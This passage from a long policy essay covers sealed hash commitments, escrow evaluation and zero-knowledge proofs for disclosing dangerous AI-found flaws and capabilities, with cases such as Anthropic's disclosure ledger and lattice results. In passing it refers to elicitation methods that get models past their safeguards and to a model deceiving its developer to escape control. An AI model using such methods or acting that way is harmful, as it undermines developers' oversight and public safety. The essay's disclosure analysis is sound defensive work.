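Anthropic never removes a hash, which is the right defence against selective opening. The one gap is that newcomers can no longer check a hash if Anthropic reverses its reveal after publication, because Anthropic then withholds the report and the sealed file.

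Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an entry. Each sealed document follows a fixed format, with its fields in alphabetical order and no spaces between them, because a stray space would change the hash. Once the embargo ends, a reader can download the document, compute its hash and compare it with the recorded hash. The document contains only a hash of the code that demonstrates the flaw, so Anthropic can publish the written report without the code.

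The list of sealed fields does not include a salt. For most entries this probably matters little, because an attacker would have to reproduce a long description, technical details and reproduction steps word for word. The identifiers add only a little protection. They appear to be eight random characters from a set of 32, so the computer in the earlier example could try all of the roughly one trillion possibilities in under 20 minutes. Anthropic records a field as empty if it did not know or did not commit the contents when it computed the hash, and an entry with most of its long fields empty would be the easiest to guess. Adding a 256-bit salt would remove the doubt with almost no extra work.

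The dates are a more serious weakness. Anthropic warns that the "Date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date when it computed the hash or first listed it. The column therefore can't settle a dispute about who was first, and such disputes are realistic. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found 18 revealed entries whose flaws the maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic may have found those flaws before the patches, but its own dates are weak evidence of that. With each dated snapshot, Anthropic also publishes a checksum, a hash of the dashboard's data. An outsider who saves a snapshot and its checksum can later show that the listed hashes existed by that day.

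### What the ledger's numbers mean

Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities by 2 November. The counts shrink at each later stage.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Those firms judged valid | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The 94.2% figure does not describe all the reports, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 straight to maintainers without the outside check. It notes that these may include false alarms. Anthropic also counts a finding as valid if the bug is real but somebody had already reported it.

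Evidence from one project suggests that unreviewed findings are less reliable. Anthropic runs a separate scanning service that sends reports to volunteer projects before any person has checked them. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had decided that 19 of the service's 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and left nine undecided. The sample is small, but it shows why a payer should not treat a sealed finding as a checked one.

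The ledger also contains many duplicates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) counted 1,654 entries marked as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Duplicates made up more than a fifth of the hashes, and Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after discovering them. A programme that paid for each commitment would have paid for many bugs twice.

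The ledger marks only 217 entries as fixed, but the dashboard shows 629 patches. One likely reason is that Anthropic does not mark an entry as fixed until it reveals the details. EconoTimes also counted 5,087 entries as disclosed, but the counts for the four statuses add up to 28 more than the total number of entries. VulnCheck suspects an error that inflates the disclosed count. The totals would fit if the 5,087 included the 217 fixed entries, which would leave 189 entries for findings that Anthropic had not yet reported. Outsiders could spot the mismatch only because Anthropic publishes the whole list.

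A commitment also does not force its author to open it. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious findings were still not public after its own deadline, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. A reward programme should name in advance who will open a record if the finder or the payer does not.

### Sealed envelopes

Scientists sealed their discoveries long before hash functions existed. The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed envelopes, or *plis cachetés*, since 1735. It had received more than 18,000 by 2012, according to Pour la Science (2013), and depositors had asked for only a small fraction to be returned or opened. The Connexion's *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission* reports that about 50 still arrive each year, almost all from people outside universities and research institutions.

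The envelopes have sometimes earned their authors credit or money. In December 1846 the Academy registered one from the American Charles Jackson, which described how inhaling ether made patients insensitive to pain. The Academy opened it the following month. William Morton also claimed the discovery, and the Academy relied on Jackson's envelope when it awarded each man a prize. In 1857 Édouard-Léon Scott de Martinville sealed his work on recording sound, and he had the envelopes opened in 1860 after learning that others were working on the same problem. He is now credited with the first device that could transcribe the voice.

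Other envelopes show the limits of sealing. In 1903 and 1904 the physicist René Blondlot presented 14 notes to the Academy, most of them on N-rays, a form of radiation he believed he had discovered. He deposited a sealed envelope before presenting each of four notes. The rays did not exist. When a visiting physicist secretly removed an essential part of the apparatus, Blondlot's assistant still reported seeing them. Blondlot never asked the Academy to open his envelopes, so the mistake did him no harm there. Louis Pasteur deposited an envelope about a silkworm disease in July 1869, six days after reading an Austrian paper on the subject. Its date is as firm as any other envelope's, although Pasteur was responding to someone else's work.

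French law gave the Academy's sealed envelopes limited force. From 1844, an inventor could not use an envelope to claim priority over a rival's patent if the Academy opened it after the rival had applied. Finders should check whether a payer's rules recognise sealed records before relying on one.

Unlike a hash, a paper envelope leaves the text itself with the Academy. A thief or a dishonest clerk could read the hazardous details, but the work can also outlive its author. In February 1940, while serving in the French army, the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin sealed his work on an equation about random motion. He died a few months later. When the Academy opened the envelope in 2000, other mathematicians recognised him as a pioneer. If he had published only a hash and kept the notebook at the front, the proof might have been lost. A finder can keep the details secret and guard against losing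 the report by publishing a hash and leaving an encrypted copy with someone who does not have the key.

### Physics papers in wartime

Nuclear physicists faced a problem similar to that of people who discover dangerous AI capabilities today. Their results could help their careers but were dangerous to publish. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*, Leo Szilard feared that research on chain reactions would help Nazi scientists. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot's team kept working on fission after war broke out in September 1939 but stopped publishing its results. Europhysics News (2009) notes that a sealed letter went to the Academy of Sciences instead.

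Two members of the team, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski, escaped to England in 1940 with their papers on the components of a nuclear reactor and how to make plutonium from uranium. The Royal Society in London took the papers in 1941 and agreed to keep them sealed "until conditions allow", according to Mills (2018), an archivist at the Society. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, wrote to the Society that publishing one of the papers would be inadvisable.

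American journals preserved credit in another way. In January 1941 *Physical Review* received a letter from Glenn Seaborg and colleagues reporting the element later named plutonium. The journal printed it in 1946 with the original date of receipt.

Seaborg's letter was published within a year of the war's end, but the Royal Society's envelopes stayed sealed until 31 May 2007. The agreement had set neither an opening date nor a clear test for when conditions allowed them to be opened. By 2007, the delay had no identifiable security purpose. A sealed record needs a review date, as a grade's restrictions do.

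### What the record leaks

A public hash hides the text but shows that somebody has sealed something, and roughly when. A long list of hashes also shows how many findings there are and how fast they arrive. The new ledger that Coopersmith (2026) described to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* had 1,611 entries on 23 May, 2,736 by late August and 7,349 by early November. The average was about 12 new entries a day over the summer and 68 a day in the autumn. Even if every duplicate arrived in the second period, the pace more than tripled.

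Such figures need careful interpretation because Anthropic updates the ledger in batches and its pace also depends on how quickly people review the findings. Even so, in June 2026 Garrity calculated from the ledger's dates, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, that ten findings had passed their deadline and 168 more would reach it within 30 days. He also estimated that reporting the whole backlog would take about 2.4 years at the pace of the first two months. An attacker could infer from this estimate that many flaws were likely to stay open for a long time.

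Nine of the ten newest rows on 2 November were dated 31 October and had a severity rating of "high" from both Claude and an outside firm. These ratings and dates could also let a reader infer that maintainers had just received a batch of serious reports, but not which software the reports concerned.

A hash posted by a lone finder may reveal more than a row among thousands in the ledger. If someone known for testing AI models on biology posts a hash a week after a major release, observers can guess the model and the field. Labels make guessing easier, and the hashes that Carlini and colleagues published in April came with short descriptions, including one of a way to bypass a smartphone's lock screen. The ledger omits even the class of bug until the embargo ends.

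A programme can hide the number and timing of findings by combining all its finders' hashes into one Merkle tree and publishing the root every week, even in weeks when nothing arrives. However, outsiders then can't count the claims each finder has sealed, which makes it easier for a finder to seal contradictory claims and reveal only the one that turns out to be right. A registrar could keep each finder's count and show it only to a payer about to give a reward. The registrar would know that each finding exists, and so belongs on the finder's list of people who could leak that fact.

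## Having a trusted evaluator check the finding

A sealed record prevents the finder from changing the claim later, but someone still has to check whether the claim is true. In escrow evaluation, the finder gives the hazardous details to an evaluator whom both sides trust, and the evaluator gives the payer a verdict without the details. A payer who then refuses to pay has learned only that the claim is true. The drawback is that at least one more person knows the details.

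### How an escrow evaluation works

The finder's first message should contain only the field, the hazard grade and the name of the model's developer. An evaluator who lacks the right skills or has a conflict of interest can then decline before learning anything dangerous. Next, the finder, payer and evaluator agree in writing who may read the material, which verdicts are possible and what happens to the files afterwards. The finder encrypts the files with a key that the evaluator has confirmed by telephone or in person, so that an impostor can't collect them. The evaluator then hashes the report and the salt and compares the result with the public commitment, so that the finder can't commit to one claim and submit another.

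The evaluator should ask for only the material needed to test the claim. To check that exploit code works, an evaluator needs the code and the vulnerable software, but not the prompts that led the model to write it. For a claim about a measured ability, the test tasks and scoring rules may be enough, because the evaluator can run the test independently. An elicitation method is harder to protect, since the evaluator usually has to use it to see whether it works.

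One attempt to reproduce a finding is rarely enough, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a method works half the time, all five of five attempts will fail about 3% of the time. If it works one time in ten, the evaluator needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it work at least once. Finders should therefore state a success rate, and they and the evaluator should agree on the number of attempts beforehand. The evaluator should also repeat the finder's comparison with an older model.

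The evaluator should choose a verdict from a short agreed list: reproduced, partly reproduced, not reproduced or unable to test. A payer who confuses the last two will blame the finder for the evaluator's lack of equipment. The evaluator should also report the model version, the date, the hazard grade and the comparison with older models, but should avoid adding explanations, because explaining why a method works can reveal how it works.

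After the check, the evaluator either keeps the files in case of a dispute or destroys them. Destroying them lowers the risk of a leak, although nobody can prove that no copy survives. If the finder still has the report and the salt, the evaluator can usually delete everything except the verdict, since the finder's copy can be authenticated against the public hash.

### Choosing the evaluator

The candidates differ in skill, in independence and in clearance, which is official permission to read classified material.

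| Evaluator | Skill | Clearance | Independence | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Knows the model best, but may lack experts in the hazard | A few staff at most | None | Looks better if the finding is minor, and may owe the reward |
| Government AI institute | Strong at testing models | Available to staff | Separate from developers, but answers to ministers | The state may want to use the finding |
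| National laboratory | Strongest on weapons | Routine | Depends on government funding | The same, with closer ties to defence agencies |
| Independent evaluator | Strong at testing models, uneven on weapons | Often none | Separate from the state | May need developers for access or income |
| Expert panel | Deep in one field | Varies by member | Members have other employers | Members may have designed the system in question |

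The direction of an evaluator's conflict of interest also matters. A developer has little reason to confirm a fault that does not exist in its own model, so its confirmation is strong evidence, while its denial is weak evidence. A finder could therefore go to the developer first, with a sealed record as protection, and stop there if the developer agrees, so that one fewer party sees the finding. If the developer disputes the claim, as Anthropic did with Amazon's report on Fable 5, the finder needs another evaluator.

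Fewer evaluators are suitable for nuclear findings. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment it exists, even if a private person produced it, though courts have never fully settled how far this rule applies. A finder in the United States could break the law by sending such information to an evaluator without a security clearance, and should get legal advice before sending it to anyone.

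### Nuclear testing behind closed doors

Anthropic has worked since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The agency could not tell Anthropic's staff which answers would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because that knowledge is classified, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its customers' conversations. According to Anthropic's August 2025 account, the agency's experts tested Claude inside a computer system approved for top-secret material, then gave the company a list of warning signs that uncleared staff could read.

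Anthropic used the list to train a classifier that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. It reported 96% accuracy in early tests on artificial conversations, which is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against determined users. The arrangement was useful because the developer could build a defence from the list without receiving the secret knowledge behind it. Outsiders, however, must rely on the two partners' account of how dangerous the model was. The developer also brought its own model to the agency, whereas a stranger with a finding would have no such working relationship.

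### Checking the HAWK and AES attacks

In July 2026 Anthropic published two mathematical attacks that Claude Mythos Preview had found with little human help. One weakens HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which show who sent a message. HAWK is meant to resist quantum computers. The other improves an attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that has seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten. Neither attack affects any system in use. Each took about $100,000 of computing to find, but one was much harder to check than the other.

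The HAWK attack runs from start to finish on HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme that the designers had offered as a target. Mythos found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours. According to The Hacker News (2026), the published program should recover a usable key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The program then signs a message with that key, and the official reference software accepts the signature, so a sceptic can check the attack by running it on a fresh key.

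Nobody can run the AES attack, because it requires the encrypted versions of about 2^105 chosen messages, far more than any system will ever process. Anthropic instead ran the full method on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key, measured separate pieces of it on the real cipher, and calculated the rest. The model found the attack in about a week, and two researchers who were not cryptography experts then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

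A payer can avoid much of this work by requiring a demonstration on a smaller target. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen proposed requiring either such a demonstration or a computer-checkable proof for AI-assisted attacks. Another cryptographer, Daniel Apon, called for a shared standard for judging such claims, because human reviewers will otherwise have too many to read.

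The agreed wording of a verdict also needs to specify how improvement is measured. Anthropic described its AES attack as 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, counting only running time. By a standard measure that also counts the data an attacker must collect, the total fell from 2^99 to 2^96.3, an improvement of about six and a half times. Both figures are accurate, but a reward that rose with the speed-up would depend heavily on which one the payer meant.

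### Working with HAWK's designers

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The same day, it announced the attack on the public mailing list of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was considering HAWK as a standard. It also gave advance copies to the US government and to companies. The designers helped to verify the result, but The Hacker News could not establish whether they had read the proof, run the code or both, and it found no independent reproduction at the time. However, Apon wrote on the mailing list within hours of the announcement that the result had checked out.

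On 29 July HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme. They confirmed that the attack roughly halved the size of the hardest calculation an attacker had to perform, and said that the obvious repairs would make HAWK uncompetitive. Green (2026) explains in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that doubling the key size would restore the lost security but undermine the efficiency that made HAWK appealing. The designers had a strong motive to find fault with the attack, so their confirmation is probably the best evidence that it works.

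Keeping the attack secret for much longer would have achieved little. An anonymous preprint dated 17 July described a different and weaker attack on HAWK, which a later forum post attributed to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A human reached results similar to Anthropic's later in the same week, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Two Dutch-based researchers had already published all but a modest step of the work leading to the attack.

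### The panel on Anthropic's lattice results

Anthropic's next cryptographic results had much higher stakes. They concerned lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, whose mathematics underlies two US encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Governments and companies are adopting these standards in case quantum computers break older encryption. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic gave drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November 2026. Anthropic published four papers on 30 November, and a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, issued its assessment the same day.

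The panel had 21 members, most of them professors in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some had ties to companies, including IBM and the investment firm a16z, but all served in a personal capacity. The members were experts with some stake in the outcome. For example, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research had helped design both standards under attack, while Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan had helped design a rival that uses unstructured lattices. Such conflicts are hard to avoid in a small field, and here they did not all favor the same conclusion.

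It is less clear who saw what. The panel writes in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic shared a collection of results with "several of us", but it does not name the recipients. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation gave more detail, according to Basis Desk's AI-written news summary, *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026). He said that about 20 lattice specialists met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that Anthropic then sent out roughly 26 results.

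The main result was a new quantum attack on structured lattices, the kind used in the standards. For a lattice with a fixed number of components, the number of steps grows roughly as *n*^(*c* log *n*), where *n* is the size of each component and *c* is a constant. This is much slower growth than anyone had thought possible, but whether the attack is usable depends on *c*. The standards set *n* at 256, which has a base-2 logarithm of 8. If *c* were 1, the attack would take 256^8, or 2^64, steps, which is low for cryptography, although only a large quantum computer could carry them out. If *c* were 16, it would take 2^1024 steps, far too many for any computer.

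The panel concluded that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards. Existing attacks need far fewer and are already infeasible. The standards also increase security by adding components rather than enlarging them, so the attack's advantage at large *n* does not apply directly. The panel therefore advised organisations to continue adopting the standards, at the highest security level each application can support. It expected the attack to improve soon, and left open whether improvements would ever threaten real systems.

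This was a judgment about what the results meant. Anthropic had proofs that a computer could check, but a verified proof does not settle its consequences for security, as Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. The panel used AI models to help estimate how many operations would be needed. According to Drake, Anthropic's own estimate fell from about 2^10,000 operations to 2^1,000 before publication, so a verdict given on 16 November could have been badly out of date two weeks later. Ryan (2026), writing for the security firm Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agreed that the results do not break lattice cryptography.

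An important part of the panel's assessment depended on Anthropic's word. The panel took comfort from the company's statement that it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices and no better attack of any kind for ordinary computers. An evaluator can test a working attack but has to trust the finder about failed attempts. The panel asked AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. A reward programme could require the same from its finders, since a record of failures helps show how hard an ability was to bring out.

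### How the lattice secret got out

Rumours spread well before the papers appeared, and many of them were wrong. *Nature* speculated about a cryptographic breakthrough on 26 November, and by the weekend people were asking whether an AI company had broken the encryption that protects banks. Drake blamed accidental leaks from a circle that was too large and used Slack, a workplace chat service, instead of an encrypted messenger. If 20 readers each had the 2% annual chance of leaking used earlier as an illustration, the chance of a leak within two weeks would have been about 1.5%. An annual rate of 2% looks far too low for a secret that interests an entire profession.

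One disclosure began when Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur outside the panel whom Anthropic's circle had briefed, publicly posted a hash of the main paper's title as a commitment. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how an outsider, Michael DeBono, recovered the title by having AI models guess plausible wordings. Adding a long random salt before hashing would have prevented this.

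The panel added to the confusion by appearing in the middle of it. Its website listed a "forthcoming" statement, and Steve Weis, who publicised the site, worked for Anthropic and had co-written the HAWK paper. Weis insisted that the group was independent. But in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, Otto (2026) found that the site did not explain how the panel chose cases, how it would publish its conclusions or whether it had any formal authority. Knodel observes that people took the existence of a coordinating group as evidence of a catastrophe. A panel that had already existed for a year and had published its rules would have attracted less attention.

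Aaronson wondered why Anthropic did not release the paper once the rumours began, since it posed no immediate danger. Drake says the company instead postponed publication twice, from 25 to 27 November and then to the 30th. The delay had some value because it gave the panel time to finish. But the panel could probably have said over the weekend that the results did not break any standard in use, and left the detailed estimate until Monday. Evaluators should agree beforehand on a short interim verdict to use if a secret starts to leak.

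### Where a finder can send a report

No public body has a general duty to receive and check dangerous findings about AI, and the existing reporting routes mostly serve developers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a centre that passes each report to every affected developer. The centre would help when a method works on several companies' models. But it would also hold details of unfixed flaws that attackers would want, so for the worst findings it should probably receive only a notice that a report exists.

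*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) describes an early-warning system for abilities with both peaceful and harmful uses. Developers and outside researchers would report to a government coordinator, who would alert the agencies able to prepare a defence. This suits an ability that no developer can patch. Companies have their own channel in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025 its members announced that they had all signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. An independent finder can use this channel only through a member.

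The law requires developers to report some harms, but seldom the discovery of a dangerous capability. Under the European Union's AI Act, the makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Act's reporting duty took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce it from August 2026. A serious incident must have caused harm, so a test showing that a model could help an attacker does not count. The result may still oblige the developer to revise its assessment of the model's risks.

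California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve actual injury or harm. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this behavior, deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the law protects certain employees who raise concerns. The law does not require officials to verify an outsider's finding or pay for it.

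According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, the White House has a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate AI-powered cyber defence, but the United States has no official equivalent for reviewing cryptographic attacks. Anthropic wrote in July that researchers, companies and governments still had to work out what to do if a model broke a cipher in use.

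### Will a government evaluator keep the finding for itself?

Governments break into computers as well as defend them, so a finder may reasonably fear that a government evaluator will confirm a method and then keep it. The United States has a formal procedure for a similar choice, whether to disclose a newly discovered flaw in software or hardware or keep it secret. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current charter dates from November 2017, agencies submit these flaws to a board of officials from security and civilian departments, with the National Security Agency as its secretariat. The board weighs the benefits of fixing a flaw against its usefulness for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, and also considers the effects on businesses and foreign partners. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency should tell the manufacturer within seven working days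 where possible. The board reconsiders any flaw it keeps secret every year.

The process gives the government wide discretion to keep flaws secret. Sensitive operations and agreements with foreign partners can restrict disclosure. US intelligence officials have reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but not how many the agencies kept secret. Secret flaws can also leak. The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before thieves obtained its tool. In May 2017, attackers used the stolen tool to spread the WannaCry malware, which disrupted hospitals across England.

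The process fits AI findings poorly. The charter covers weaknesses in information systems and excludes the misuse of features a product already has. If a model discovers an unknown flaw in a web browser, the flaw falls within the charter, but the model's ability to discover such flaws probably does not. An official who learned a new elicitation method would have no clear obligation under the process to tell the developer.

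A finder's best protection is to have readers outside the government, because an agency gains little by hiding a method from a developer who already has it. Anthropic briefed independent cryptographers and the US government on the same day, so the cryptographers would have noticed an attempt to bury the results. The drawback is that more people read the finding. A written promise from a government institute is weaker protection, because the institute may have no power to bind its country's intelligence services.

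### Splitting the material between evaluators

A finder can also divide the work between two evaluators. The first could run the prompts on a machine that encrypts the answers and sends them to the second, who judges how dangerous the answers are without seeing the prompts. A break-in at either office would then expose only part of the finding. A specialist in viruses could also judge an answer without learning how to get past a model's safeguards.

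Splitting works less well when one part is dangerous alone. An answer that would help someone build a weapon is hazardous even if someone else holds the prompt, and the evaluator with the prompt could run it again elsewhere. Two offices of the same government can also put the parts back together. Choosing evaluators in different countries makes this harder, but export and secrecy laws may prevent them from sharing anything. A skilled agency may also need only a hint to work out the rest, as the near-simultaneous attacks on HAWK suggest.

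It is easier to split the storage of a finding among several parties than to split the checking. The finder can encrypt the file and divide the key into three pieces, so that any two pieces rebuild the key but one alone reveals nothing about it. If evaluators in three countries hold one piece each, no single government can open the file, and the file can still be opened if one piece is lost. This protects the material before and after the evaluation, but during the evaluation someone normally has to open the file and read it.

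### What the evaluator and outsiders learn

An evaluator who reproduces a finding learns the method and often sees how to improve it. They keep that knowledge after deleting the files, and it may be useful in their own job or research. The knowledge can also be worth money before publication. For example, anyone in the lattice circle who held cryptocurrency knew during the weekend of rumours what the papers did and did not break. An evaluator's contract should forbid trading on a finding and require the evaluator to declare any later work that draws on it.

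Outsiders should learn nothing until the payer acts, and then only the verdict. But the choice of evaluator can reveal the field earlier, since hiring a virologist suggests that the finding involves viruses. An evaluator who handles many kinds of finding under one name reveals less than a specialist panel formed for a single case. Outsiders also have to trust whoever wrote the verdict. In the lattice case, cryptographers had to do so only briefly, because Anthropic released the papers on the same day as the panel's statement. If a finding's details had to stay secret for years, outsiders would have to rely on the evaluator's verdict alone for all that time.

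## Proving a finding without revealing it

An escrow evaluator has to read the hazardous details, and everyone else has to trust the evaluator. For some findings, a zero-knowledge proof removes both requirements, because anyone can check it and it reveals only that a statement is true. In March 2026, researchers led by Google used one to announce a way for future quantum computers to break widely used cryptography with fewer computing resources, without publishing the method. Within weeks, outsiders forged a proof that appeared to show a better result, and two months after the announcement a French researcher published a comparable method.

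### What the proof guarantees

Suppose a finder has a red ball and a green ball, which a colour-blind evaluator cannot tell apart. The finder wants to prove that the colours differ without saying which ball is which. The evaluator puts both balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A finder who sees the colours always answers correctly, while a bluffer has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row.

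The exchange has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

- **Completeness:** a finder with a true claim can convince the evaluator.
- **Soundness:** a finder with a false claim will fail, except with a tiny probability, in this case 1 in 2^20.
- **Zero knowledge:** the evaluator learns only that the claim is true. The evaluator already knew the right answer to every question, and could have written out the whole exchange alone. It therefore cannot contain any news about which ball is red.

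A recording of the exchange would not convince anyone else, because the finder and evaluator could have rehearsed it. A finder who wants to convince the public needs a proof that works without a live questioner. The usual solution, the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, replaces the evaluator's coin tosses with the output of a hash function, which the finder cannot control. The result is a file that anyone can check at any time.

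### Running a secret input through a public program

Designing a separate proof for every claim would take experts months. A zero-knowledge virtual machine avoids this by proving that an ordinary program ran correctly. The finder publishes a checking program, runs it on a private input, and publishes the result with the proof.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives a small example. A program adds two private numbers and publishes the sum. Someone who enters 2 and 3 gets a proof that the program ran and that its output was 5. Readers can check the proof but cannot tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

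The machine works in four steps:

1. A compiler translates the checking program into simple processor instructions. A short verification key identifies the compiled program, so readers know which program the proof is about.
2. The finder runs the program on the private input while the machine records the processor's state after every instruction.
3. Each state follows from the one before by a fixed rule. The machine turns those rules into equations and proves that the record satisfies them.
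4. If the program is long, the machine cuts the record into pieces, proves each piece, and combines the results into one short proof.

The public result can still give the secret away. If the program in the example published the product of the two numbers as well as their sum, readers could work out from 5 and 6 that the inputs were 2 and 3. The proof would still be zero-knowledge in the technical sense, because it reveals nothing beyond the statement. The finder has to make sure that the statement itself is safe to publish.

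### Google's hidden circuits

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates what a quantum computer would need to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much of the internet. No existing quantum computer could do it. The attack is a circuit, a list of operations for the computer to carry out. It mainly requires logical qubits, which are units of error-corrected quantum memory, and Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes.

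The team had two circuits that would break a key, one with at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other with 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. Either could run on fewer than half a million physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. A machine that had done the first half of the work in advance could break a Bitcoin key in about nine minutes.

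Google's team had always published such circuits in full. This time it withheld them, arguing that the details could help an attacker, while defenders could learn from the totals alone how little time they had. An embargo of a few months would not have helped, because replacing cryptography takes years. But the team also worried that bare numbers would look unscientific, and that unsupported alarms can damage a currency whose value depends on public confidence. Google consulted the US government before publishing, according to *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026).

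The proof covers point addition, the most expensive part of the attack, on the curve that Bitcoin uses. The circuits belong to a class that an ordinary computer can simulate, so the public checking program could test them. It took a secret circuit as its private input, published a hash of it as a commitment, and generated 9,024 pseudo-random test inputs. It then simulated the circuit on every input, compared the answers with the correct ones, and checked that the circuit stayed within these public limits:

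| Limit for one point addition | Low-qubit circuit | Low-gate circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 1,175 | 1,425 |
| Toffoli gates, on average | 2.7 million | 2.1 million |
| Operations of all kinds | 17 million | 17 million |

Readers have to work out the headline figures from these limits on their own. A full attack uses 28 point additions, each with about 197,000 extra Toffoli gates for table lookups. For the low-qubit circuit, 28 × (2.7 million + 0.197 million) is about 81 million gates, which is under the announced 90 million. The attack also needs 16 more qubits, for a total of 1,191.

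The proof does not cover this last part of the reasoning. *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, from the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, points out that the proof would not detect a mistake elsewhere in the attack. The figure of half a million physical qubits also depends on engineers keeping error rates low on a far larger machine than anyone has built.

Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that their statement leaked two design choices. Both were standard in earlier published work, so an attacker would probably have guessed them.

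### What 9,024 tests show

If a circuit gives the wrong answer on a share *e* of all inputs, it passes 9,024 independent random tests with probability (1 − *e*)^9024. The last column of the table shows the average number of different such circuits a cheater would have to try before one passed.

| Share of inputs the circuit gets wrong | Chance of passing | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
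| 1% | 4 × 10^−40 | 2 × 10^39 |
| 0.2% | 0.000000014 | 70 million |
| 0.1% | 0.00012 | 8,300 |
| 0.01% | 0.41 | 2 or 3 |

The number of attempts matters because nobody outside Google chose the test inputs. The program derived them from the bytes of the secret circuit. A dishonest prover could make a harmless change to the circuit, such as swapping the order of two unrelated operations, and get a completely new set of inputs. The prover could repeat this in private until a faulty circuit passed, and would need to generate the computationally intensive proof only once. A circuit that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs would pass about once in 8,300 attempts, so a patient cheat could get one through. The test therefore establishes that the circuits are right at least 99% of the time, as Babbush and colleagues claim, but it does not establish that they are right 99.9% of the time.

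For this attack, 99% is probably enough because the quantum algorithm tolerates some wrong values. Symbolic Software still wants a formal analysis of how the errors add up over a full attack. If each of the 28 additions independently made 1% of the values wrong, roughly 25% would be wrong by the end, so the attacker would sometimes have to run the attack again.

A reward programme can prevent private retries by choosing the test inputs after the finder has published a commitment. If the proof is meant for the public, the inputs can come from a later random event that nobody controls, such as a lottery draw. Each new attempt then needs a new commitment, so a registrar who counts a finder's commitments will notice if there are thousands.

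### The forged proof

About two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published its own proof, for a circuit that appeared to beat both of Google's. The proof passed Google's verification software, but the circuit it described had 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates, which any real circuit for this task would need.

Keegan Ryan, who did the work, had found bugs in the checking program and made no advance in quantum computing. One bug caused the program to miss Toffoli gates when given a malformed input, and the forged circuit used almost six million of them. Another let a circuit perform steps that are impossible on a quantum computer. The mathematics of the proof system worked as designed and correctly proved that the faulty program had run.

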